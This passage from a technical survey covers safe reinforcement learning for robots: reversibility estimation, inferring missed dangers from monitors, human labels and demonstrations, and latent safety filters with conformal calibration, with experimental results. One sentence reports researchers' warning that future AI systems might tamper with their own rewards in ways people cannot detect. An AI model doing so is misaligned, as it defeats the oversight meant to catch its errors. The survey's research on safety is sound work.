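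The person who resets the robot also labels some of the states it has visited since the last reset as reversible or irreversible. An agent that enters an irreversible state remains in irreversible states until someone intervenes, so each run has at most one boundary between the two kinds. The algorithm finds this boundary by binary search, which needs about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 states. During training, an action that leads to an irreversible state gets the value of receiving less than the worst possible reward forever, much like the crash penalty of Thomas and colleagues.

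| Simulated task | Irreversible event | Requests for help | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | Mug dropped out of bounds | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg falls off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Robot flips onto its back | about 750 | 8,748 |

On the first two tasks, PAINT needed far fewer interventions than Leave No Trace, though Leave No Trace uses no labels. On the third, PAINT needed about as many interventions as a method that received a label at each of 3 million steps.

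In a fourth task, a maze with trenches, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because it reduces the area to explore, but it would be a handicap if the goal moved. Marking an irreversible state as reversible is a more serious error. This may happen when the agent first encounters a type of irreversible state late in training, and the agent will then stay stuck without asking for help.

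### Using the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate reversibility without labels or resets. Ferret's blog post about the method, *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, but the ball bounces back, so either of its positions may come first in a random pair of observations.

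The algorithm draws two observations from the same stretch of experience, shuffles them, and trains a network to predict which came first. Let $\psi(s',s)$ be the probability that $s$ comes after $s'$, given that both occur. The estimated reversibility of an action, $\bar\phi(s,a)$, is the average of $\psi(s',s)$ over the states $s'$ to which the action may lead. It is about 0.5 for the ball and 0 for the glass. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

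$$\bar\phi(s,a) \ge \tfrac12\,\phi_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent's current policy $\pi$ ever returns to $s$. An estimate of 0.05 thus means that this policy returns at most 10% of the time.

A different policy might still find a way back. If the current policy chooses every action with probability at least $\rho$, then an action that some policy can reverse within $K$ steps has $\bar\phi \ge \rho^K/2$. This bound quickly becomes too small to be useful as $K$ grows. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push that takes 17 moves to undo. For an agent choosing at random among four moves, $\bar\phi$ would have to be below about $3\times10^{-11}$ to rule out such a return.

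The estimate has two uses. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward for steps that seem hard to reverse. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects such actions and draws again from the policy until it gets an acceptable one. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, RAC kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps even though the underlying policy chose moves at random. Its estimator had trained only on random attempts lasting about 20 steps. Two standard algorithms without RAC reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In a grid world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with RAC learned to reach its goal without stepping on the grass, though it learned more slowly.

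The order of events can also reflect the agent's habits. If a robot always cleans the kitchen before the hall, the network may wrongly classify the move from the kitchen to the hall as irreversible. To avoid this, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the policy changing during training and staying partly random.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) instead counts how often the agent returns to a state within $K$ steps of taking an action there. This count depends on what the agent chooses to do as well as on whether it can return, since an agent that heads efficiently for its goal never returns to the states along the way. The algorithm penalises actions with few returns and puts the agent back in its previous state when an action is much worse than expected. Falls in a cliff-walking grid world dropped by more than 99.8%, mostly because of this rollback. But rollback works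 only where something outside the agent can undo its actions, as in a simulator, so the result is little evidence about how the method handles truly irreversible steps.

### Unfamiliar is not irreversible

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses a similar comparison of forward and backward transitions to detect unfamiliar dynamics, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck motor. Despite its name, the method, ACTI, doesn't test whether the agent can go back or whether a state is dangerous.

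ACTI trains one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one, both on normal runs. It compares how well the two models fit each new transition:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

The alarm score is the distance of $i_t$ from its normal value at that point in a run, averaged over 20 steps. Across six environments, ACTI distinguished faulty from normal runs with an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the best earlier method.

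Without the backward model, the detector had a statistically indistinguishable AUC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this forward-only version. In the game Breakout, the raw value of $i_t$ did no better than chance (0.49), while its distance from normal scored 0.92. Transitions that looked more one-way than usual were therefore no more likely to be faulty. An alarm based on distance from normal also misses familiar dangers. If normal runs include drops into a crater, another drop looks normal.

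### Irreversible is not unsafe

The car from the first section can't reverse, so it can never return to a cell it has left. A strict returnability rule would therefore keep it parked. The rule would reject $(4,1)$, where the car can easily stop, as well as $(0,2)$, where it is certain to crash. If the car had a reverse gear, the same rule would classify every state correctly, because the car could brake and back up from all 20 safe states and from none of the four lost ones. Returnability matches safety when failures are permanent and the agent can undo everything else. Tasks with craters or falling poles come close to meeting both conditions, but many ordinary tasks don't.

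Many irreversible actions, such as breaking an egg to cook it or sending most emails, do no harm, and some, such as defusing a bomb, make things safer. A robot that refuses all irreversible actions can't do much useful work. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible move, for example because a target lies against a wall. RAC with perfect estimates would make those levels unsolvable. An agent with RAE solved nearly all of 1,000 levels, because it could accept the penalty when the reward outweighed it. PAINT avoids the problem by assuming that the best policy never leaves the reversible states.

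An agent can also cause harm on a route that leads back to the start. Suppose a hospital robot rattles past the wards every night and wakes the patients. It always returns to its charging station, so its reset policy never fails and PAINT's classifier flags nothing. Including the patients in the state description could reveal the harm, since their lost sleep is irreversible too. But a complete description would also include the time and the wear on the wheels, and then the robot could never return to any state. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count, which takes less work than listing every failure but requires the same kind of judgement about what matters.

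## How are unsafe states found when the safety rule is incomplete?

Engineers often have a safety rule that catches most dangers but misses some. The hospital robot's rule might cover collisions and falls but not waking the patients. To find the dangers a rule misses, researchers have used the failures that follow unflagged states, people's judgments of real or simulated runs, and experts' behaviour.

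### Extending a monitor that misses some dangers

Ro and colleagues train a safety estimator alongside the task controller to catch hidden unsafe states that a safety monitor misses. The estimator learns from the monitor's output which other states are dangerous, then produces an action mask, which marks the actions the controller should avoid.

The estimator has to carry the monitor's warnings backwards, which Ro and colleagues do with a modified Bellman equation. A simple equation with the same purpose gives each action a danger score:

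$$D(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the monitor flags the next state } s',\\ \gamma \min_{a'} D(s',a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The car's worn brakes respond one step late, but the monitor still flags only crashes and the original four dead ends. It doesn't flag $(2,2)$, yet all three actions there score 1, because braking and holding speed now both take the car to $(0,2)$, which is flagged, and accelerating crashes it. If the car isn't already braking, this single backward step finds all six dead ends that the wear has added.

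Ro and colleagues tested their estimator on an inverted pendulum, a 1-metre, 2-kilogram bar that the controller must keep upright with horizontal pushes of 2 newtons to the left or right. If the bar is uniform and the push acts at its tip, the push is too weak to stop a stationary bar from falling once it leans more than about 12 degrees. The push also can't stop a bar that leans less but is already falling fast enough, so a monitor that checks only for large angles would miss many unsafe states.

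Violations fell by 37% with the estimator. Fewer occurred early in training, and the controller learned faster. But the test covered only one small simulated task.

Ro and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the estimated unsafe set covers every truly unsafe state. An estimator trained on the monitor's output cannot learn that a state is unsafe if the monitor never flags what that state leads to. They also had not yet worked out how to update the monitor with what the estimator learns.

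### Finding the bad step in a rejected run

TraCeS, Low and Kumar's method, doesn't use a monitor. Its only feedback is a yes-or-no safety label for a whole run or part of one. The learner isn't given the safety cost of each step or the acceptable total.

A neural network splits the estimated probability that a run is safe into one factor per step:

$$\hat P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p_t, \qquad 0 \le p_t \le 1.$$

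Each $p_t$ is the estimated probability of safety after step $t$ divided by the estimate before it. If the estimate goes from 1 to 0.95 to 0.19 and then stays at 0.19, the factors are 0.95, 0.2 and 1, so the second step accounts for most of the drop.

One label can't determine these factors, because 0.2 followed by 1 has the same product as 1 followed by 0.2. The network has to learn them by comparing many labeled runs and fragments of runs. If an annotator approves the drive as far as $(0,2)$ but rejects it once it includes the crash, the network assigns the low factor to the crash, and a safety critic still has to propagate that risk back to the earlier mistake.

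The agent maximises its reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log p_t\Big] \ge \log 0.9.$$

Without discounting, this ensures that the estimated probability of safety averages at least 90%. But discounting again gives less weight to distant failures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 50% chance of a violation at step 200 would satisfy the constraint.

Because no factor can exceed 1, a run can't become safe again after a violation. This suits crashes and overspent budgets. In the ICML 2026 version of TraCeS, Low and Kumar state that they designed the method for irreversible violations like these.

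Low and Kumar tested the 2025 version of TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. The hidden rule allowed up to 25 unsafe steps per run, each counted as a cost of 1. They first trained the safety network on existing recordings until it was about 95% accurate, then collected more labels while the agent learned. They compared TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian, which is given the true costs, and with the method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), which learns the costs but is given the limit. The table shows the average reward and cost for four tasks, with the number of runs labelled during training in brackets.

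| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Chirra and colleagues | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 18.3, cost 23.5 | 14.3, cost 33.8 (7,479) | 17.4, cost 11.3 (4,005) |
| Ant | 3,313, cost 14.4 | 2,221, cost 5.8 (9,036) | 2,885, cost 19.5 (4,657) |
| Cheetah | 3,008, cost 2.1 | 2,469, cost 0.5 (4,349) | 2,373, cost 22.4 (2,749) |
| Walker | 2,682, cost 10.3 | 2,798, cost 0.3 (15,227) | 2,211, cost 24.1 (5,735) |

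TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. On four of them, its reward was 5% to 21% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. The walker's average cost was so close to the limit that some of the eight training runs probably exceeded it.

Low and Kumar also tried estimating the costs and the budget directly. This is difficult because adding the same amount to the budget and to a run's total cost leaves the prediction unchanged. The resulting policy for a hopping robot had an average cost of 284.

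A script with access to the true rule supplied all the labels in these experiments. Human annotators would be less consistent, and the 2026 version includes tests with noisy and contradictory labels. Even with perfect labels, the blame often peaked slightly late, in the five steps after the total cost passed 25.

### Rules that depend on history

Some safety rules can't be written as a list of unsafe states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) let a robot leave a zone for at most 15% of any 20 consecutive steps, so a fourth step outside is a violation. The robot's position and speed alone don't show whether a step outside is its third or its fourth.

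The network therefore compresses the run so far into a vector $h$ and scores each step using the state, the action and $h$. The policy also receives $h$, so it can act more cautiously when its allowance is nearly used up. The pair $(s,h)$ in effect becomes the state, which a safety critic can take as input as usual.

For each of nine tasks, a script labelled about 400,000 runs, and the network reached 97% to 99% accuracy. Low and Kumar report that the agents learned safe policies, with a target of 90% of runs obeying the rule throughout. When they withheld $h$ from the policy and the critics, performance fell on three tasks but remained reasonable on most of the others. They suggest that the current state often contains hints about recent history.

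The training runs came from an agent that ignored the rule, so it had to commit many violations before the network could learn from them.

### Asking people about imagined runs

People can also label dangers that the agent has never encountered. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. The method aims to avoid exploring unsafe states, such as a robot ending up in a ditch (Leike and Reddy, 2019, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*).

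ReQueST first learns from recorded data how the environment behaves. It then searches for an imagined run $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p$ is the learned probability of the run, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels. The search uses four versions of $J$:

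- disagreement between the networks, to find cases they can't yet classify;
- high predicted reward, to find bad behaviour that they wrongly approve;
- low predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger;
- distance from earlier examples, to cover unfamiliar behaviour.

In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal near its starting point, with a trap in the far corner. Reddy and colleagues then moved the starting point next to the trap. Two baselines that received feedback only on real runs had never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

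The test favoured ReQueST, because Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the trap where the baselines would rarely go. They also let ReQueST query any position on the map, whether or not the agent could reach it. A program with access to the true rewards answered the queries.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena with an unguarded edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall off. A network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips of predicted runs and drawing a curve for each clip that was low wherever the agent came close to the edge.

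A standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all by the contractors who recorded the exploration. Its agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. Removing the contractors' falls from the data and repeating the labelling did not significantly change the agent's safety.

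The reward network in this experiment scores one image at a time, so it couldn't distinguish a car that can still stop from one that can't. The agent can still distinguish them because it simulates 128 possible futures of 100 steps each and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. This works only if the learned model predicts the failure. If the recordings contain no car with worn brakes, the model will predict that such a car stops in time.

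Rahtz and colleagues identify two further limits of the method. First, some dangers arise without a visible lead-up. For example, a porcelain cup held by a robot high above a stone floor is safe until the robot's grip opens. Second, the method assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state. The researchers warn that this assumption may fail for future AI systems that tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't detect.

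Engineers can use real crashes instead of imagined ones if they have a place where crashes do no harm. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide with a moving obstacle in a 10-by-10 practice grid. They trained a classifier to recognise states within two steps of a collision, and it reached 92% accuracy. In larger, unfamiliar grids, the classifier decided when to replace exploration with a fixed safe policy, and the agent had far fewer collisions. The obstacle moved the same way in every grid, and the classifier would have no examples of a danger missing from the practice grid.

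### Inferring the rule from what experts avoid

Experts who repeatedly pass up an easy reward may be following an unstated rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this idea to infer constraints from demonstrations. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The usual approach looks for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations likely.

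Inferring constraints from an expert's drives can fail, as the level crossing three cells from the wall shows. The car earns reward for moving forward, so an expert has no reason to stop before the wall. Its drives would look the same whether the law forbids stopping on the crossing, forbids stopping anywhere on the road, or allows stopping in either place. The smallest set of constraints that fits those drives is therefore empty.

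Papadopoulos and Vouros don't try to recover the rule. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates the probability $I(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones, and the agent learns from a mixed reward:

$$R(s,a) = I(s)\,r(s,a) + (1-I(s))\,r_s(s),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $r_s \le 0$ is a penalty for unfamiliar states. SafeQIL also lowers the Q-value of an action in an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the estimate for the nearest demonstrated example. This keeps a large reward from luring the agent into unknown territory.

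An earlier approach multiplies the safety probabilities of every step in a run. If 99 steps score 1 and one scores 0.01, the run scores 0.01, even if the agent immediately returned to safety. SafeQIL scores steps separately, so the agent can earn reward again once it is back in familiar states. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar actions have lower values than demonstrated ones when $I$ is always 0 or 1, but acknowledge that this guarantee fails when $I$ is a probability.

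SafeQIL would discourage stopping on the crossing only because no expert stopped there, so it would also discourage stopping one cell earlier, where no expert stopped either. Demonstrations can also be hard to obtain, and Low and Kumar argue that people often find it easier to recognise unsafe behaviour than to demonstrate the right behaviour.

### What unlabelled transitions cannot reveal

All of these methods need a signal correlated with the danger the safety rule omits. For example, suppose two operators run identical cars on identical roads, but only one forbids stopping on the crossing, so $(3,0)$ is a failure state only for that operator. Each gives a learning algorithm an unlabeled log of positions, speeds and actions.

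Both logs come from the same probability distribution, so the algorithm cannot tell the operators apart. If it marks $(3,0)$ as unsafe with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $q$ for the operator who allows stopping and $1-q$ for the one who forbids it. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so the algorithm is wrong at least half the time for one of the operators, however long the log is. Looking for dead ends doesn't help, because the car can drive on from $(3,0)$. Adding trains to the log might show that a stopped car delays them, but not whether the operator counts a delay as a failure.

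A weak signal is enough to break the tie. Suppose an inspector judges whether stopping on the crossing is acceptable and is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote over 100 such judgements will be right about 97% of the time. But if the inspector doesn't know that the operator forbids stopping there, more judgements won't help, because they will all be wrong in the same way.

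## What happens when the danger cannot be observed directly?

An agent can have a complete safety rule and still be unable to observe the danger. Kim and colleagues tested such a case with a robot arm that held an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and the arm had to avoid spilling more than five grains. Tilting the bottle causes a failure only if it contains rice, but the full and empty bottles look the same on camera until the rice comes out. Researchers call such an environment partially observable, because the agent's observations aren't enough to determine the environment's state.

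### Tracking every state the agent might be in

If the environment has a finite number of states and known rules, a shield (a component that blocks unsafe actions) can keep a list of every state that fits what the agent has seen so far. Let $B$ be this set. After the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, the new set is

$$B' = \{\, s' : a \text{ can lead from some } s \in B \text{ to } s', \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } o \,\}.$$

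Suppose again that the car's speedometer is broken, and the car is two cells from the wall at speed 1 or 2. Holding speed is safe from $(2,1)$ but leads from $(2,2)$ to the dead end $(0,2)$, so the shield allows only braking. If the car is still two cells from the wall after braking, its speed was 1 and it has stopped. If it is one cell away, its speed was 2 and is now 1. Either way, $B$ shrinks to a single state. Similarly, a shield for the bottle would block tilting until some other observation, such as the bottle's weight, ruled out the rice.

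To find the dead ends, the backward algorithm from the second section runs on sets of states instead of single states. It permits an action in $B$ only if the action can't cause a failure from any state in $B$ and every set that might follow is safe. Checking the states one at a time would miss some dead ends. For example, fog might hide whether there is a wall just ahead of the car or a lorry close behind it. The car must brake in the first case and must not brake in the second. A driver who could see would survive either, but no action is safe in both, so the set is a dead end even though neither state is one on its own.

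Working with sets of states takes much more computation, because $n$ states can form $2^n-1$ non-empty sets. The car's 24 non-crash states give almost 16.8 million. Partial information reduces this number considerably. If the car's position is always observed and only its speed is hidden, there are at most 15 sets for each of the six positions, or 90 in total.

Like the strict algorithm in the second section, the shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state, even if the chance is one in a million. Its guarantee also fails if $B$ doesn't include the true state, which can happen when the brakes have worn. Sometimes the agent then observes something that no state in $B$ could have produced. This leaves $B$ empty and reveals the error, but perhaps too late for the agent to stop.

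### From camera images to a safety filter

Nobody can list the states of a robot that learns from images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter for this case. It works on a latent state, the short code into which a neural network compresses what the robot observes. Building and using one takes five steps:

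1. Train an encoder that turns each observation into a latent state $z$.
2. Train a world model on recorded runs to predict the next latent state from $z$ and an action.
3. Label recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. Run reinforcement learning inside the world model, using the discounted safety equation from the section on safety critics with $\ell$ as the margin. This gives a value function $V(z)$ and a safety policy that tries to keep the value high.
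5. While the robot works, predict the latent state $\hat z$ that the task policy's next action will produce. If $V(\hat z)$ is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$, let the safety policy act instead.

People label only the failures they can see, and step 4 finds the dead ends that precede them. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a 28-step run that ended with both red blocks on the table, the classifier flagged only the last image, but the value function marked the state as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

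Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They used 250 starting states from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based safety policy avoided it in 240 cases, only slightly fewer than the 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position and heading.

In 50 trials of the block task, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. With a filter based on expected risk, trained in the same world model, blocks still toppled in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

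A real robot arm then had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled Skittles. To produce bad behavior, one task policy was trained on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. These samples are small, but they suggest that the filter could prevent spills without hindering a competent policy.

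### When the latent state leaves out the danger

The latent state replaces the set $B$, but nothing forces it to distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Kim and colleagues point out that engineers who choose the state variables at least know which ones the robot can't measure. A learned latent state may not represent the missing quantity at all.

They distinguish two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is breaking the rule now. This was the problem with the pan of wax in the first section, which the robot usually failed to lift in time when it used the colour-only filter. In a prediction gap, as with the rice, the robot can recognise a failure but can't predict it.

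To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$ an observation $X$ removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the wax, the estimate was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared ones. Ordinary accuracy hid much of this difference. A simple classifier was right on 87% of the colour images, but only 63% when safe and overheated images counted equally.

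A filter with an estimation gap can learn to avoid the evidence of a failure instead of the failure. In a simulated version of the wax task, a vehicle had to get off a hot plate before overheating, but the colour images showed the damage only after it left. The safety policy that used only colour images therefore learned to stop on the plate.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by training the world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, so that the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but because it still couldn't measure the temperature, it intervened earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than a filter with both cameras.

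In the rice experiment, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that went on to cause a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each model with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a threshold that keeps new errors below a chosen rate. They recorded 50 spills and chose thresholds that should let through about 12% of actions that cause spills. The colour-only filter then had to block any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch had to block only those at 24% or more.

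| Filter | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration limited spills equally well for both filters. But without the touch sensor, the filter also stopped the robot from pouring from 82% of the empty bottles. A lower threshold can't replace the missing touch data, so it makes the filter treat full and empty bottles alike as probably full.

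Sometimes the camera records the danger but the encoder discards it. In the block scenes from the first section, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares two encoders built for planning with a separate one trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder's code has just 20 numbers but keeps the block's position. At the same rate of missed hazards, the filter using this encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the filters using the other two. The advantage disappeared at a miss rate of 20%.

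### When the predicted future is false

Even if a latent state contains everything relevant, the filter can make a wrong decision when the world model mispredicts the consequences. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model of the simulated car on data without any right turns. The filter then marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error made the filter too cautious, but others make it too optimistic. The Skittles filter, trained only on a red bag, also prevented spills from green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had not been trained on how they move.

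*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts a safety filter's threshold while the robot is working, based on the filter's past errors. Before each action, the critic predicts a safety value $Q_t$. Once the next image arrives, the filter recalculates this value as $R_t$ from the discounted safety equation. The score $\max\{Q_t-R_t,\,0\}$ measures how much the prediction overestimated safety. ACoFi raises the threshold for the task policy's next action by $q_t$, a high quantile of the past scores.

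Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that new cases are interchangeable with the calibration data, which successive steps of a run are not. ACoFi therefore uses adaptive conformal inference, which changes the quantile after every step. Let $\alpha$ be the target rate of misses, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the latest score exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. The filter uses the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile and updates

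$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the settings for the car test below, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and every other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Over $T$ steps, the share of misses is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{\lambda T} = 0.2 + \frac{17}{T},$$

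whatever the data look like. The same bound covers the share of steps on which the task policy takes the robot to a state with a learned value below the required minimum. For a run of 600 steps it is about 23%.

ACoFi did far better than this in practice. On a simulated car with random disturbances to its speed, its steering or both, runs of about 600 steps had 3.4 to 4.8 low-value steps with a fixed threshold and 1.7 to 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder navigation task with 1,000 steps, ACoFi with $\alpha=0.2$ reduced low-value steps from 140 to 36. With either filter, the policy reached only about 1.2 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

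However, both the guarantee and these counts concern the learned value, not collisions. If the critic learned from an inaccurate model, the two numbers that ACoFi compares can agree and both be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle.

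They found a similar weakness in UNISafe, a latent filter from 2025. Like Dyna-SAuR, it treats a state as a failure when the predictions of several networks disagree. On the slippery patch, the networks all made the same wrong prediction, and this car crashed too.

*Measuring the model's error.* At each step, Cao and Bansal's own filter computes the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one encoded from the robot's new image, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past distances into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within this radius of the next prediction for the lowest value, and overrides the task policy if that value is too low. On the slippery patch, the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the car steered away in time. A cap on the radius, set from calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching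 latent states that don't correspond to any real situation.

Cao and Bansal also tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, some of which had originally missed, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. On ordinary throws, all four prevented a substantial number. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the original latent filter prevented few misses, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the camera images arrived ten frames late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many misses as the new one. The search roughly doubled the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, which is short enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

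Replays can't show whether a robot would finish its task after an intervention. In a simulated task, an arm continued after interventions as it moved a globe past a vase to a shelf. Under altered conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate, but it also left more runs unfinished than it did under normal conditions.

The theorem behind the method promises less than these results suggest. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the model's error exceeds the radius is at most

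$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{\lambda T},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ are the tolerances used to set the cap. On the real arm, both were 0.25, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem therefore guarantees, with 75% probability, that the error stays within the radius on at least 44% of steps. The remaining steps could include the ones just before a failure. The result also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this.

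The method also does not close an estimation gap. The wax can burn while the prediction matches the encoded image perfectly if neither contains the wax's temperature.

### New robots and new rules

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) applied latent filters to the Unitree G1, a walking robot 1.32 metres tall. The filter changes only the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, while a separate controller moves the joints. Li compared a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Li trained the filters first in simulation and then on 157 recorded runs of the real robot. In every test on the real robot, a bin stood close to its direct path. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

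| Sensors used by the filter | Simulation | Real robot, before extra training | Real robot, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| LiDAR | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 18% | 20% | 10% |

The real robot made only ten runs per condition, so each run accounts for 10 percentage points. The gap between camera and LiDAR is larger than that, which makes sense because LiDAR measures the distance to the bin directly. Li's critics learned from transitions in the simulator. Adding an optional world model, used only to look one step ahead, changed the number of real collisions by at most one in ten runs.

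A latent filter normally enforces a single rule, fixed when its classifier is trained. Tabbara and colleagues instead gave one filter camera images and a written instruction such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task of moving a block past other objects, the filter cut collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. Replacing the images with exact object positions raised the success rate to 60% but left the collision rate at 46%, so poor vision was only part of the problem.

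The filter did respond to the wording. In tests where the arm headed straight for one of two objects, it hit the object named in the instruction 26% of the time and the other object 74% of the time. With objects the filter had not been trained on, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

Written rules also need failure labels, which came from the simulator in these tests. Tabbara and colleagues checked whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could provide these labels. They showed eleven models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 56% of the violations and 95% of the safe images. Two models labelled every image safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% of the violations but also flagged 64% of the safe images.

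The same action can be safe for one robot and dangerous for another with longer arms. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots by giving it a link-by-link description of each arm. In simulation, they trained it on four of five robots at a time and tested it on all five, with a drink carton in the path of a planner that ignored it. The planner alone collided in 64% of runs. The filter reduced this to 40% on the robots it had trained with and 50% on the one left out, but the success rate also fell, from 32% to 24% and 29%, respectively. Training on several robots helped somewhat, since with filters trained on only one, the other robots collided in 54% of runs. Results varied widely between robots. The Aloha-AgileX's collision rate fell from 66% to 13% when training included its data, but the Piper's rose from 52% to 56% when its data were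 left out.

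## How does a set of unsafe states become a limit on actions?

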